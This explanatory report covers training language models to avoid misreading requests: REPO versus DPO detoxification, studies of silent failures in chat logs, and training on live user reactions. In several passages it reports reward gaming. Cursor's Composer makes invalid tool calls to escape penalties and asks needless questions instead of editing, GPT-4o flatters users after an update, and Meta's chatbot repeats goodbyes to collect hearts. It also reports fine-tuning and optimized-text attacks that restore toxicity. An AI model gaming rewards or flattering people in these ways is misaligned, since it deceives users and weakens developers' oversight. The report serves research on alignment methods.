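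If DPO leaves the unwanted ability in place, a developer might try to remove it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called REPO. It uses the same kind of data as DPO, with a harmless and a toxic continuation of each prompt, but it trains the model's internal states as well as its outputs.

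The researchers attach a small network, the discriminator, to the last layer. For each token, the discriminator tries to tell from the state whether the text is a toxic continuation or a harmless one. The two networks train against each other:

Discriminator: minimize L_dom

Model: minimize α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_dom

L_dom measures the discriminator's errors, so the minus sign rewards the model for making the two kinds of state indistinguishable. L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's, and α balances the two terms. The model predicts each token from its final state, so if the state partway through an insult looks like the state partway through a polite sentence, the model should continue politely.

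The main test was whether toxicity came back under attack. The table shows average toxicity scores on prompts the researchers hadn't used in training.

| | GPT-2 Medium, DPO | GPT-2 Medium, REPO | Gemma-2B, DPO | Gemma-2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After training | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| After fine-tuning on toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
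| With text optimized to restore the old states | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| With the change in states projected out | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO was only slightly better than DPO before the attacks. Its clearest advantage was against optimized text, which made the DPO-trained GPT-2 more toxic than the original model but had almost no effect on the REPO version. On Gemma-2B, the same attack had little effect on either version.

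Fine-tuning on toxic examples restored 29 percent of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2, compared with 46 percent for DPO, so "erasure" is too strong a word for the result. A new probe might also find traces that the one small discriminator missed. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones might respond differently.

### From toxicity to misreading

A toxic continuation is unwelcome after nearly any request, so a developer can weaken toxicity everywhere with little loss. The both-genres query is wrong only when the person wants something else, so a repaired model must still be able to write it and must keep the components that produce it. Surviving components were a sign of suppression in the toxicity studies, but they are not when the problem is a misreading. That repair should be judged by whether the model uses the components for the right requests.

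If REPO were applied to the film request, with the thrillers-only query as the text to keep and the both-genres query as the text to erase, the discriminator could most easily tell the two apart by the opening bracket. To prevent this, the model would have to stop representing whether a bracket is open. That could make the model worse at the counterpart request and any other query that needs brackets. L_retain offers little protection, because none of the queries it covers would contain brackets.

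Adding counterpart requests removes that problem, but it also makes each query right for some requests and wrong for others. The discriminator could then succeed only by detecting whether the query fits the request, and erasing that information would make the model less able to notice a misreading. For misreadings, a developer would want to strengthen this information and connect it to the model's choice of query.

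The findings about DPO apply to misreadings better than the remedy does. DPO keeps the model near its starting point whatever the preference pairs are about, so training on misreadings is also likely to make small changes spread across the network. But the toxicity experiments never required a model to produce a text for one request and avoid the same text for another, so they can't show whether DPO would learn that distinction from data that required it.

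### The measurement that is missing

No study appears to have probed a model's reading of a request before and after training on its misreadings. The nearest work probes the quality of answers. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six preference methods and tested how easily a probe could distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. GRPO made this easier, as did KTO, which uses individually labeled responses. DPO made it harder in two of the models, apparently because it rotated features that the original and trained models shared. The researchers didn't alter the models' internal states, so they can't tell whether any of these changes affected the answers.

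Models have much of the ability to tell good responses from bad ones before preference training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that probes for preferred responses were about equally accurate on models with and without this training. Accuracy varied more by dataset; it was above 75 percent on one and around 60 percent on another. It is unknown whether the same holds for a model's readings of a request.

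To find out, researchers could place the film request after remarks that settle its meaning. Half of the remarks would make the budget apply only to thrillers, and half would make it apply to both genres. The researchers would need to vary the wording and hold back some phrasings for testing, so that a classifier using only the words could not make the same predictions as the probe. They would record the model's internal state at the end of the request, before it writes anything, and train one probe to predict what the person meant and another to predict which query the model will write.

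They would repeat this after training the model on its misreadings. The most informative requests are those the model misread before training and answers correctly afterward.

| What the state at the end of the request shows | Before training | After training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended reading | No | Yes | The model has learned to infer the meaning |
| The intended reading | Yes | Yes | The model already knew the meaning and has learned to act on it |
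| The both-genres reading | Yes | Yes | A later step blocks the wrong query |

Researchers would need to retrain the probes after the model changes, because an old probe can fail on rotated features even when the information is still there. They should also swap the states recorded for the two meanings and check whether the query changes to match. Without this test, they couldn't rule out that the probe is detecting information the model doesn't use. Models that reason at length before answering may settle on an interpretation only partway through, so researchers would have to repeat these measurements at several points in the reasoning.

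## Which misreadings show up in real conversations

Most of the experiments so far used requests whose meaning the researchers already knew. A company with a chatbot can also collect misreadings from its users' conversations. The easiest way to find them is to look for complaints, but this misses any misreading that users don't notice or don't mention.

### Failures that nobody mentions

In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof estimated how many failures this approach would miss. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after removing immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit conversations. WildChat is a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats.

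AI annotators found failures in 63 percent of the sampled conversations. They called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the model or repeating the request, and invisible otherwise. Of the conversations with failures, 12 percent had only visible ones, 79 percent had only invisible ones, and 9 percent had both, meaning the user reacted to one problem but missed another.

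Silent mismatches, misreadings that neither side mentions, were one of the three most common types of invisible failure. Each of those three types was more common than all 7,632 visible failures combined, so silent mismatches occurred in more than 12 percent of failed conversations. They were especially associated with creative writing, while visible failures were most associated with software development, where users can often check the result.

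Complaints could reveal roughly half of the misreadings at most. The annotators didn't sort the visible failures by type, but even if all of them were misreadings, silent mismatches would outnumber them. A more realistic guess uses the ChatGPT conversations that students sent to Ojewale and colleagues, where a third of the reported failures were misreadings. If the same is true of WildChat's visible failures, users pointed out a misreading in about 2,500 conversations, while more than 7,600 contained a silent one. Complaints would then reveal less than a quarter of the misreadings, leaving aside the mixed conversations.

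The overall figure of 79 percent partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63 percent of them, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50 percent. A developer whose users tend to write several messages can therefore expect to hear about more of the failures.

### How reliable the labels are

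To annotate the conversations, three models first tagged each one for signals such as the AI missing the user's intent or the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what type.

To check the second stage, the researchers had GPT-5.4 make the same decisions for 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed 94 percent of the time on the kind of failure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. For silent mismatches, kappa was 0.73. But both models were reading the same summaries, so this mainly shows that they interpreted the tags alike. When they worked directly from the conversations, kappa fell to 0.62 for the kind of failure and 0.50 for silent mismatches. Agreement was also weaker on the tags most relevant here, at 0.55 for whether the AI had missed the user's intent and only 0.20 for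 whether it had silently assumed something. The estimate for silent mismatches is therefore less certain than the first agreement figures suggest.

The chatbots in WildChat are also old. To estimate how newer models would do, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

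Some of the measured improvement may come from the choice of annotator. Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable than the models in WildChat, which helps it recognize their mistakes. It has no such advantage over the newer models, one of which is Opus 4.6 itself, so it may miss misreadings that it would also have made.

Habits that lead to misreadings declined less than failures did. The annotators found a silent assumption in 15.8 percent of the original answers and 10.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. They tagged 39.5 percent of the original answers and 21.7 percent of Sonnet's as lacking a clarification that might have helped. Newer models may simply guess better, but the low agreement on these tags makes the comparison uncertain.

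WildChat can still provide some evidence about current use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with the models' real traffic. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the estimated rates of undesirable behavior were off by a factor of about three on average. The estimates were far less accurate for behaviors connected with tools and long tasks. None of the 19 behaviors they tracked was misreading a request, so this is only indirect support for using WildChat to study misreadings.

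### What people say when they write again

People who do continue a conversation often comment on the previous answer. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations closely and found feedback in the second message of 30. In LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback. The LMSYS figure isn't representative, because the conversations came from an earlier study that had selected them for their feedback.

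Liu and colleagues distinguish praise from four kinds of negative feedback, in which the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. Praise was rare and a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, it often came after the model answered a harmful request it should have refused, so rewarding praised answers would encourage the model to comply with such requests.

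Most of the negative feedback was about answers, not refusals, which made up less than 3 percent of responses. But the four categories don't separate misreadings from other failures. "That's wrong" could refer to a misread request, a factual error or a faulty calculation.

Automatic detection adds more errors. With the researchers' improved instructions, 61 percent of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36 percent of the real cases. Newer models would probably do better, but the task isn't easy for people either. When two of the researchers labeled messages, their agreement, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind.

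### A correction, a change of mind or a new request

One of Liu and colleagues' examples of negative feedback is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user may have expected labels from the start, or thought of them only after seeing the plot. In the second case, the original answer was reasonable given the request, and penalizing it would be a mistake.

The same problem arises after the film request. Suppose the model applies the budget to both genres and the user sends one of these replies:

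| Reply | What it means | Was the first query a misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I meant the budget only for the thrillers." | Correction | Yes |
| "Actually, let's drop the budget for the horror films." | Change of mind | No |
| "Now sort them by release date." | New request | Not on this evidence |

The first two replies call for the same new query, so a program that compares the first query with the one that finally satisfied the user would label both as misreadings. Only their wording distinguishes them, but many users would write "horror films with any budget", which fits either explanation.

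Liu and colleagues don't count ordinary next steps and follow-up questions as feedback, which rules out the clearest new requests but doesn't settle cases like the plot labels. For training, a developer needs to know what the person would have said about the answer's interpretation of their request before seeing the answer. If a reply doesn't make that clear, the developer can still use it to improve the next response, but should leave the first response out of the negative examples.

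### Mixed results from training on complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn negative feedback, guided by the user's complaint. For comparison, it also answered the same requests from scratch and answered a random set of requests. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of about 20,000 answers. They also tried KTO, which simply encouraged the answers that users praised and discouraged those they complained about.

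The table shows the results of training on WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly simple questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
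| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did worse than answering from scratch and left Vicuna below its starting score. Vicuna's results are better evidence of the complaints' effect, because Mistral started so low that a supply of good answers was bound to help it.

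Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow explicit instructions less closely, which would lower its WildBench scores because the requests there tend to be clear and detailed.

The second explanation resembles a failed counterpart test. If a user asks for a plot and later requests labels, the rewritten answer includes labels from the start. A model trained on many such answers may learn to add whatever people often ask for next, even when the request already specifies everything the user wants. Follow-ups that were new requests would make this worse, because the rewritten answers would then include things the user hadn't wanted at first.

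### Half of Claude conversations contain friction

The largest recent source of evidence is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford researchers studied 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, randomly sampled between April 25 and May 9, 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own automated tool and gave the researchers only grouped results.

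They found friction in 49.7 percent of the conversations. Friction means anything that slowed the user's progress toward a goal, including misunderstandings, false facts and rounds of clarification, even if the user and the model went on to solve the problem. The figure is therefore not comparable with the failure rate of under 10 percent for newer models on WildChat requests. The last column below converts each share to a percentage of all conversations.

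| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User said too little and the model misinterpreted the request | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Limits on what the model could do | 28.5% | 14.2% |
| User said too little | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Model invented information | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| Other problems with the model | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| User had adversarial aims | 0.6% | 0.3% |

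The model alone was responsible for 38.6 percent of the friction and the user alone for 19.4 percent. In the largest category, both were responsible. The film request belongs there because the user didn't say what the budget covered and the model guessed. Altogether, users had said too little in 60.8 percent of the conversations with friction. This fits the earlier finding that over half of 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information.

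The labeling model attributed hardly any of the friction to an assistant misreading a clear request. Such misreadings may be rare, but the labeling may also have undercounted them. The labeling model had to name one main cause, and almost any misunderstood request looks underspecified in hindsight. The researchers had also refined their instructions on only ten WildChat conversations per question, until the model's labels matched their own, and they couldn't check the labels on Claude conversations.

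Users corrected the model or supplied what it lacked in 49.7 percent of these conversations, and rephrased the request in another 22.3 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the finding that only 12 percent of failed WildChat conversations were visible failures, because the two studies start from different sets of conversations. Shao and colleagues counted reactions only where the labeling model had detected friction, and a silent mismatch leaves little friction to detect, so their percentages don't show how often problems surface.

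### Whose misreadings reach the training data

Some people are much more likely than others to point out a problem. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) rated how skillfully people used AI in about 21,000 conversations from a larger version of WildChat. The most fluent users ran into failures in 64 percent of their conversations, partly because they attempted harder tasks, and 59 percent of those failures were visible. The least fluent users ran into failures in only 24 percent of theirs, and 12 percent of those failures were visible.

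By these figures, 100 conversations with the most fluent users would contain about 38 visible failures, compared with about 3 in 100 conversations with the least fluent. A developer who trained on complaints would learn far more from each conversation with a fluent user. The difference comes partly from how fluency was rated, because pushing back and refining a request counted as signs of fluency.

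This selection effect also makes it hard to tell whether training worked. Among 100 failed conversations with the proportions found in WildChat, users would notice 12 failures and miss 79, leaving aside the 9 mixed ones. Suppose training on complaints reduces the noticed failures from 12 to 3. The table compares three ways this could happen.

| What training did | Noticed | Unnoticed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
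| Before training | 12 | 79 | 91 |
| Corrected only the kinds of failure that users notice | 3 | 79 | 82 |
| Made some failures harder to notice | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Reduced all failures equally | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Complaints fall by 75 percent in all three rows, but total failures fall by 10 percent in the first, stay the same in the second, and fall by 75 percent in the third. Only the third row would suggest repair, and you can't tell it from the other two by counting complaints.

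The second possibility doesn't require the model to hide anything. Suppose 200 people make the film request. Half want the budget to apply to both genres, and half want it to apply only to thrillers. The model can't tell them apart, and applies the budget to both genres 70 percent of the time. It then misreads 100 requests: in 70, the list leaves out horror films that the person wanted, and in 30, it includes horror films with the wrong budget.

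People can see an unwanted film on the screen, but they can easily overlook a missing one. If 60 percent of people notice the unwanted films and 10 percent notice the missing ones, there will be 18 complaints about unwanted films and 7 about missing ones. Penalizing the queries that drew complaints would mostly push the model away from the thrillers-only reading. If it then applied the budget to both genres every time, it would still misread 100 requests, but complaints would fall from 25 to 10. Training would strengthen the model's original bias because the mistakes that bias causes are harder to notice.

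### What a log leaves out

A log contains what a person wrote, but not what they meant, so an annotator has to infer the user's goal from the same words the model had. If the annotator also applies the budget to both genres, it will find nothing wrong with the film list. The count of silent mismatches can therefore be too low. It can also be too high if annotators imagine a goal the user never had.

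Silence after an answer is equally hard to interpret. The most common invisible failure in WildChat was the walkaway, in which the user leaves without a resolution. But users may also leave because the answer was good enough, or because they found the rest of what they needed elsewhere.

Asking users about their goals helps reveal mistakes, but not ones the users haven't noticed. Students in Ojewale and colleagues' study rated their satisfaction with their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average. The researchers recorded a failure only when a student's note or rating indicated that the goal had not been met, so they would not have recorded one if the student had never noticed the missing horror film.

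To count such cases, researchers would have to ask a random sample of users what they meant, whether or not they had complained. After the film request, researchers could ask each user whether they meant "thrillers with a 20M budget and any horror film" or "only films with a 20M budget". Asking before the user sees the model's list would prevent the list from changing what they say they wanted.

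## Training on the reactions of live users

Some developers train directly on users' reactions because they can collect them during ordinary use, without interrupting people to ask what they meant. A reaction can be a written reply, an emoji, or a programmer's decision to keep or delete some code. It shows what the person thought of the answer, but may not show whether the model understood the request.

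### Scoring an answer again after the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the written reply. Their method treats each answer in a conversation as follows:

1. Take the conversation so far (x), the answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. Add o to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer.
3. Compute the probability of each token of the old answer under this new prompt, without generating a new answer.
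4. Subtract each token's log-probability under the original prompt to get its score.
5. Make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

The score is the one introduced earlier, written here as a difference:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

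| Token | Original probability | Probability given the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| The comma after it | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |

Training reinforces the answer "YES" and makes the model less likely to continue past it. The user doesn't have to point out the comma, because the model infers the problem from the complaint. A thumbs-down on the whole response would have made "YES" less likely too.

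Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. If users choose their replies according to how much they value the exchange, and the model updates on a reply as Bayes' rule prescribes, then the average score of a whole answer is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the value of the answer to the user and Z is a normalizing term. They call these assumptions idealized. Z also depends on the answer, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more valuable answer. And a user who hasn't noticed a missing horror film will reply as if the list were complete, so at best the method learns the value that users perceive.

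### Results from 14,000 logged conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of dissatisfaction, corrections or requests for revision. About 14,000 of these conversations had a second user message, which gave the researchers around 50,000 answers that users had replied to. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
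|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The last two columns come from ArenaHard, whose hard prompts cover mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B improved on every measure. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on ArenaHard's hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret users' replies.

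IFEval is the most relevant test because it checks instructions like "YES or NO only", but gains there were at most 1.3 points. None of the tests measures whether a model picks the right meaning of an ambiguous request.

The choice of conversations also mattered. With a random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on hard prompts. Most user replies in such a sample provide little training signal. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found no explicit feedback in about 82 percent of them. The method itself partly limits the effect of such replies. For example, when a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the scores of the email's tokens stayed close to zero.

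### Other models' mistakes

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers, and the Qwen and Olmo models only rescored them, so this experiment did not train the models on their own misreadings. A misreading typical of GPT-3.5 Turbo may be rare in Qwen3-8B, whose own habitual misreadings may not appear in the data.

The formula makes this problem worse because, for the same score, it pushes harder against mistakes the model rarely makes. A token that falls from 0.70 to 0.07 in hindsight scores −2.30, and so does one that falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The push on a token's logit is its score times one minus its original probability, so it is −0.69 for the first token and −2.28 for the second. A model that writes its own answers rarely produces the second token, so it rarely receives the larger penalty. With logged answers, it receives that penalty as often as the other model made the mistake.

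The gains don't come from imitating the logged answers, though. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

### What a correction can teach

Training on a correction can repair a misreading only if the model had enough information to avoid it. The person who asked about water had already said "YES or NO", so the model can learn to follow such instructions more closely. The person who asked for films gave no sign of what the budget covered, so their correction can teach the model only a different default. If they had said earlier that they only like thrillers with a decent budget, the same correction could teach the model to use that remark.

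The method also doesn't distinguish corrections from changes of mind or new requests. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of a draft email, and casual words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores. The researchers expect the model to write future work emails more formally, which helps only if the user wanted a formal email from the start.

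A filter could remove some of these cases. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to decide whether a reply contains a meaningful correction. If so, that model condenses the correction into a short hint, and the token scores depend on the hint instead of the raw reply. Every reply also yields a rating of 1, 0 or −1 for the whole answer. The filter would ignore a bare "thanks", but it would still have to distinguish a correction from a change of mind.

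### Simulated users with fixed tastes

In separate experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on replies to the models' own answers. The users were simulated, and each had a lasting preference about style. One liked concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge playing that user preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time, and this rose to more than 95 percent after 200 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preference.

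In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones. The method can change a model quickly, but these tests were much easier than correcting misreadings. The simulated user commented on the same preference every time, and the judge was told to ignore factual accuracy. A preference for short answers applies to every request, whereas the right scope for a budget varies by request. A closer test would use simulated users whose meaning varies and can be inferred from their earlier remarks.

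Friendly replies can also have unintended effects. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used a similar setup with 20 harmful requests that Qwen3-14B initially refused or answered safely. Simulated users praised the refusals. Even so, repeated training on the model's own answers raised its rate of compliance with new harmful requests from 31 percent to as much as 55 percent. The rate reached 64 percent in a variant where the model saw the user's message before writing the training answers.

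The researchers reported each model at its most harmful point in training. Randomly generated harmless requests did not produce the effect. Although the result concerns safety rather than misreading, it shows that token scores can teach a model something quite different from the content of the reply. A developer who trains on corrections should also test behavior that the corrections don't cover.

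### A new version of Composer every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data are on-policy.

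Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The model's edits remained in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also arrived 10.3 percent faster.

The company reported these results itself and gave no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The percentages are presumably relative changes. If so, and if 10 percent of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, the new rate would be about 9.7 percent. The faster responses might explain some of the drop, since people who wait less may complain less.

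### Questions that avoid a penalty

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those calls as negative examples.

A similar problem involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Suppose an edit the user keeps scores 1, an edit the user rejects scores −1, and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being kept then scores −0.2 on average, so asking scores higher, even when the request is clear and the code is just difficult to write. The model doesn't need to plan to exploit this, because training makes higher-scoring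 behavior more common.

Cursor's actual reward was more complicated, and Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in it meant the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. They say the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if they hadn't changed the reward. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the model's behavior, but they don't say what they changed. One solution would be to score a question by how the task turns out after the user replies, as ACT and CLEAT do.

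Asking instead of guessing is often right, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Composer asked questions when it risked a penalty, rather than when the request was ambiguous. In the film example, a model trained this way might ask which decade the person prefers. That would postpone the both-genres query without helping the model learn the budget.

In addition to users' reactions, Cursor uses separate tests for handling ambiguous prompts, leaving code alone when the user only asked a question, and coping with interruptions (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Using the first two together makes it harder for a model to score well by always editing or always asking questions.

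### Hints at the point of the mistake

A reaction to a long task may not show where the model went wrong. Cursor's Composer can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise signal. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, then trains the model to respond the same way without the hint. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) classifies this as self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with the hint in its context.

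In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and receives the error "Tool not found". The hint lists the available tools, so the teacher assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher probability to a valid one. Training moves the student toward those probabilities for that turn only. The rest of the task still affects training through the ordinary reward.

Cursor used such hints for coding style, communication and other behaviors, but doesn't report how much they helped. Kara and Ersoy's experiment with step-by-step critiques gives some reason to expect that precise feedback works better than a single reward. *MIMESIS* (2026) applies a related idea to conversations, using a simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write a coaching note for each response.

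Whether a hint helps with misreadings would depend on its content. The hint "The budget applies only to thrillers" would improve the teacher's query, but the student could learn only a new default from it. The hint "Check what the user said earlier about budgets" would point the teacher to information the student also has, so the student could learn to look for it. The second hint is therefore more likely to produce repair, provided the conversation contains such a remark.

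### When users like the wrong answer

People can also approve of responses that don't serve them well. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

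The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

The tests before release had looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

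A sycophantic model may misread what someone wants, or it may recognize that they want an honest opinion and flatter them anyway. Neither fault would show up in the ratings. If someone asks for a frank assessment of a business plan, receives praise and clicks thumbs-up, training treats the answer as a success.

Meta measured a similar effect more precisely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as a reward alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

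| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Strong | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28 percent increase meant roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both trained versions ended about half as many messages with a question such as "How can I help you further?"

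Composer's reward had encouraged too many questions, while Meta's discouraged them. Most of the questions Meta's chatbot stopped asking were probably polite offers of help, but a chatbot that tries to end conversations gives people fewer chances to correct it.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), rewarding a chatbot whenever the user replied produced more controversial messages than any other signal tested, possibly because users tend to respond to provocation.

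### What fewer complaints can show

Cursor's A/B test is better evidence than a fall in complaints over time because, if the company assigned users at random, a difference between the versions can't come from a change in who was using them. The test shows that the new version caused fewer complaints, but not that it understood more requests.

A model could also draw fewer complaints by asking more questions, without reading requests any better. Suppose a model makes an edit for each of 100 requests and misreads 30 of them, and 18 of the wrong edits draw complaints. A new version asks questions about half of the requests, chosen at random, and edits the rest. If it misreads requests at the same rate, it makes 15 wrong edits, and 9 of them draw complaints, half as many as before.

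Counting complaints per edit would reveal this, because the rate is still 18 percent. But if the model asks mainly about requests it would have misread, that rate falls too. The model has then learned when it is likely to be wrong, which is useful, but it may still choose the wrong reading when it can't ask.

Edits that stay in the code are somewhat better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone writing a complaint. But programmers also keep edits with mistakes they haven't noticed, and users didn't mention most of the failures in WildChat. Asking a sample of users in both groups what they meant would show whether the model understood them better or they only objected less.

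Complaints can even rise when a model becomes easier to correct. Suppose 70 people receive a film list that wrongly leaves out some horror films, and only 7 notice the mistake and correct the model. If the model adds "I applied the budget to both genres", perhaps 42 will. The model has misread no more requests, and 35 more people have a chance to get the films they wanted. But complaints are six times as common, so a reward for avoiding them would teach the model to leave that sentence out.
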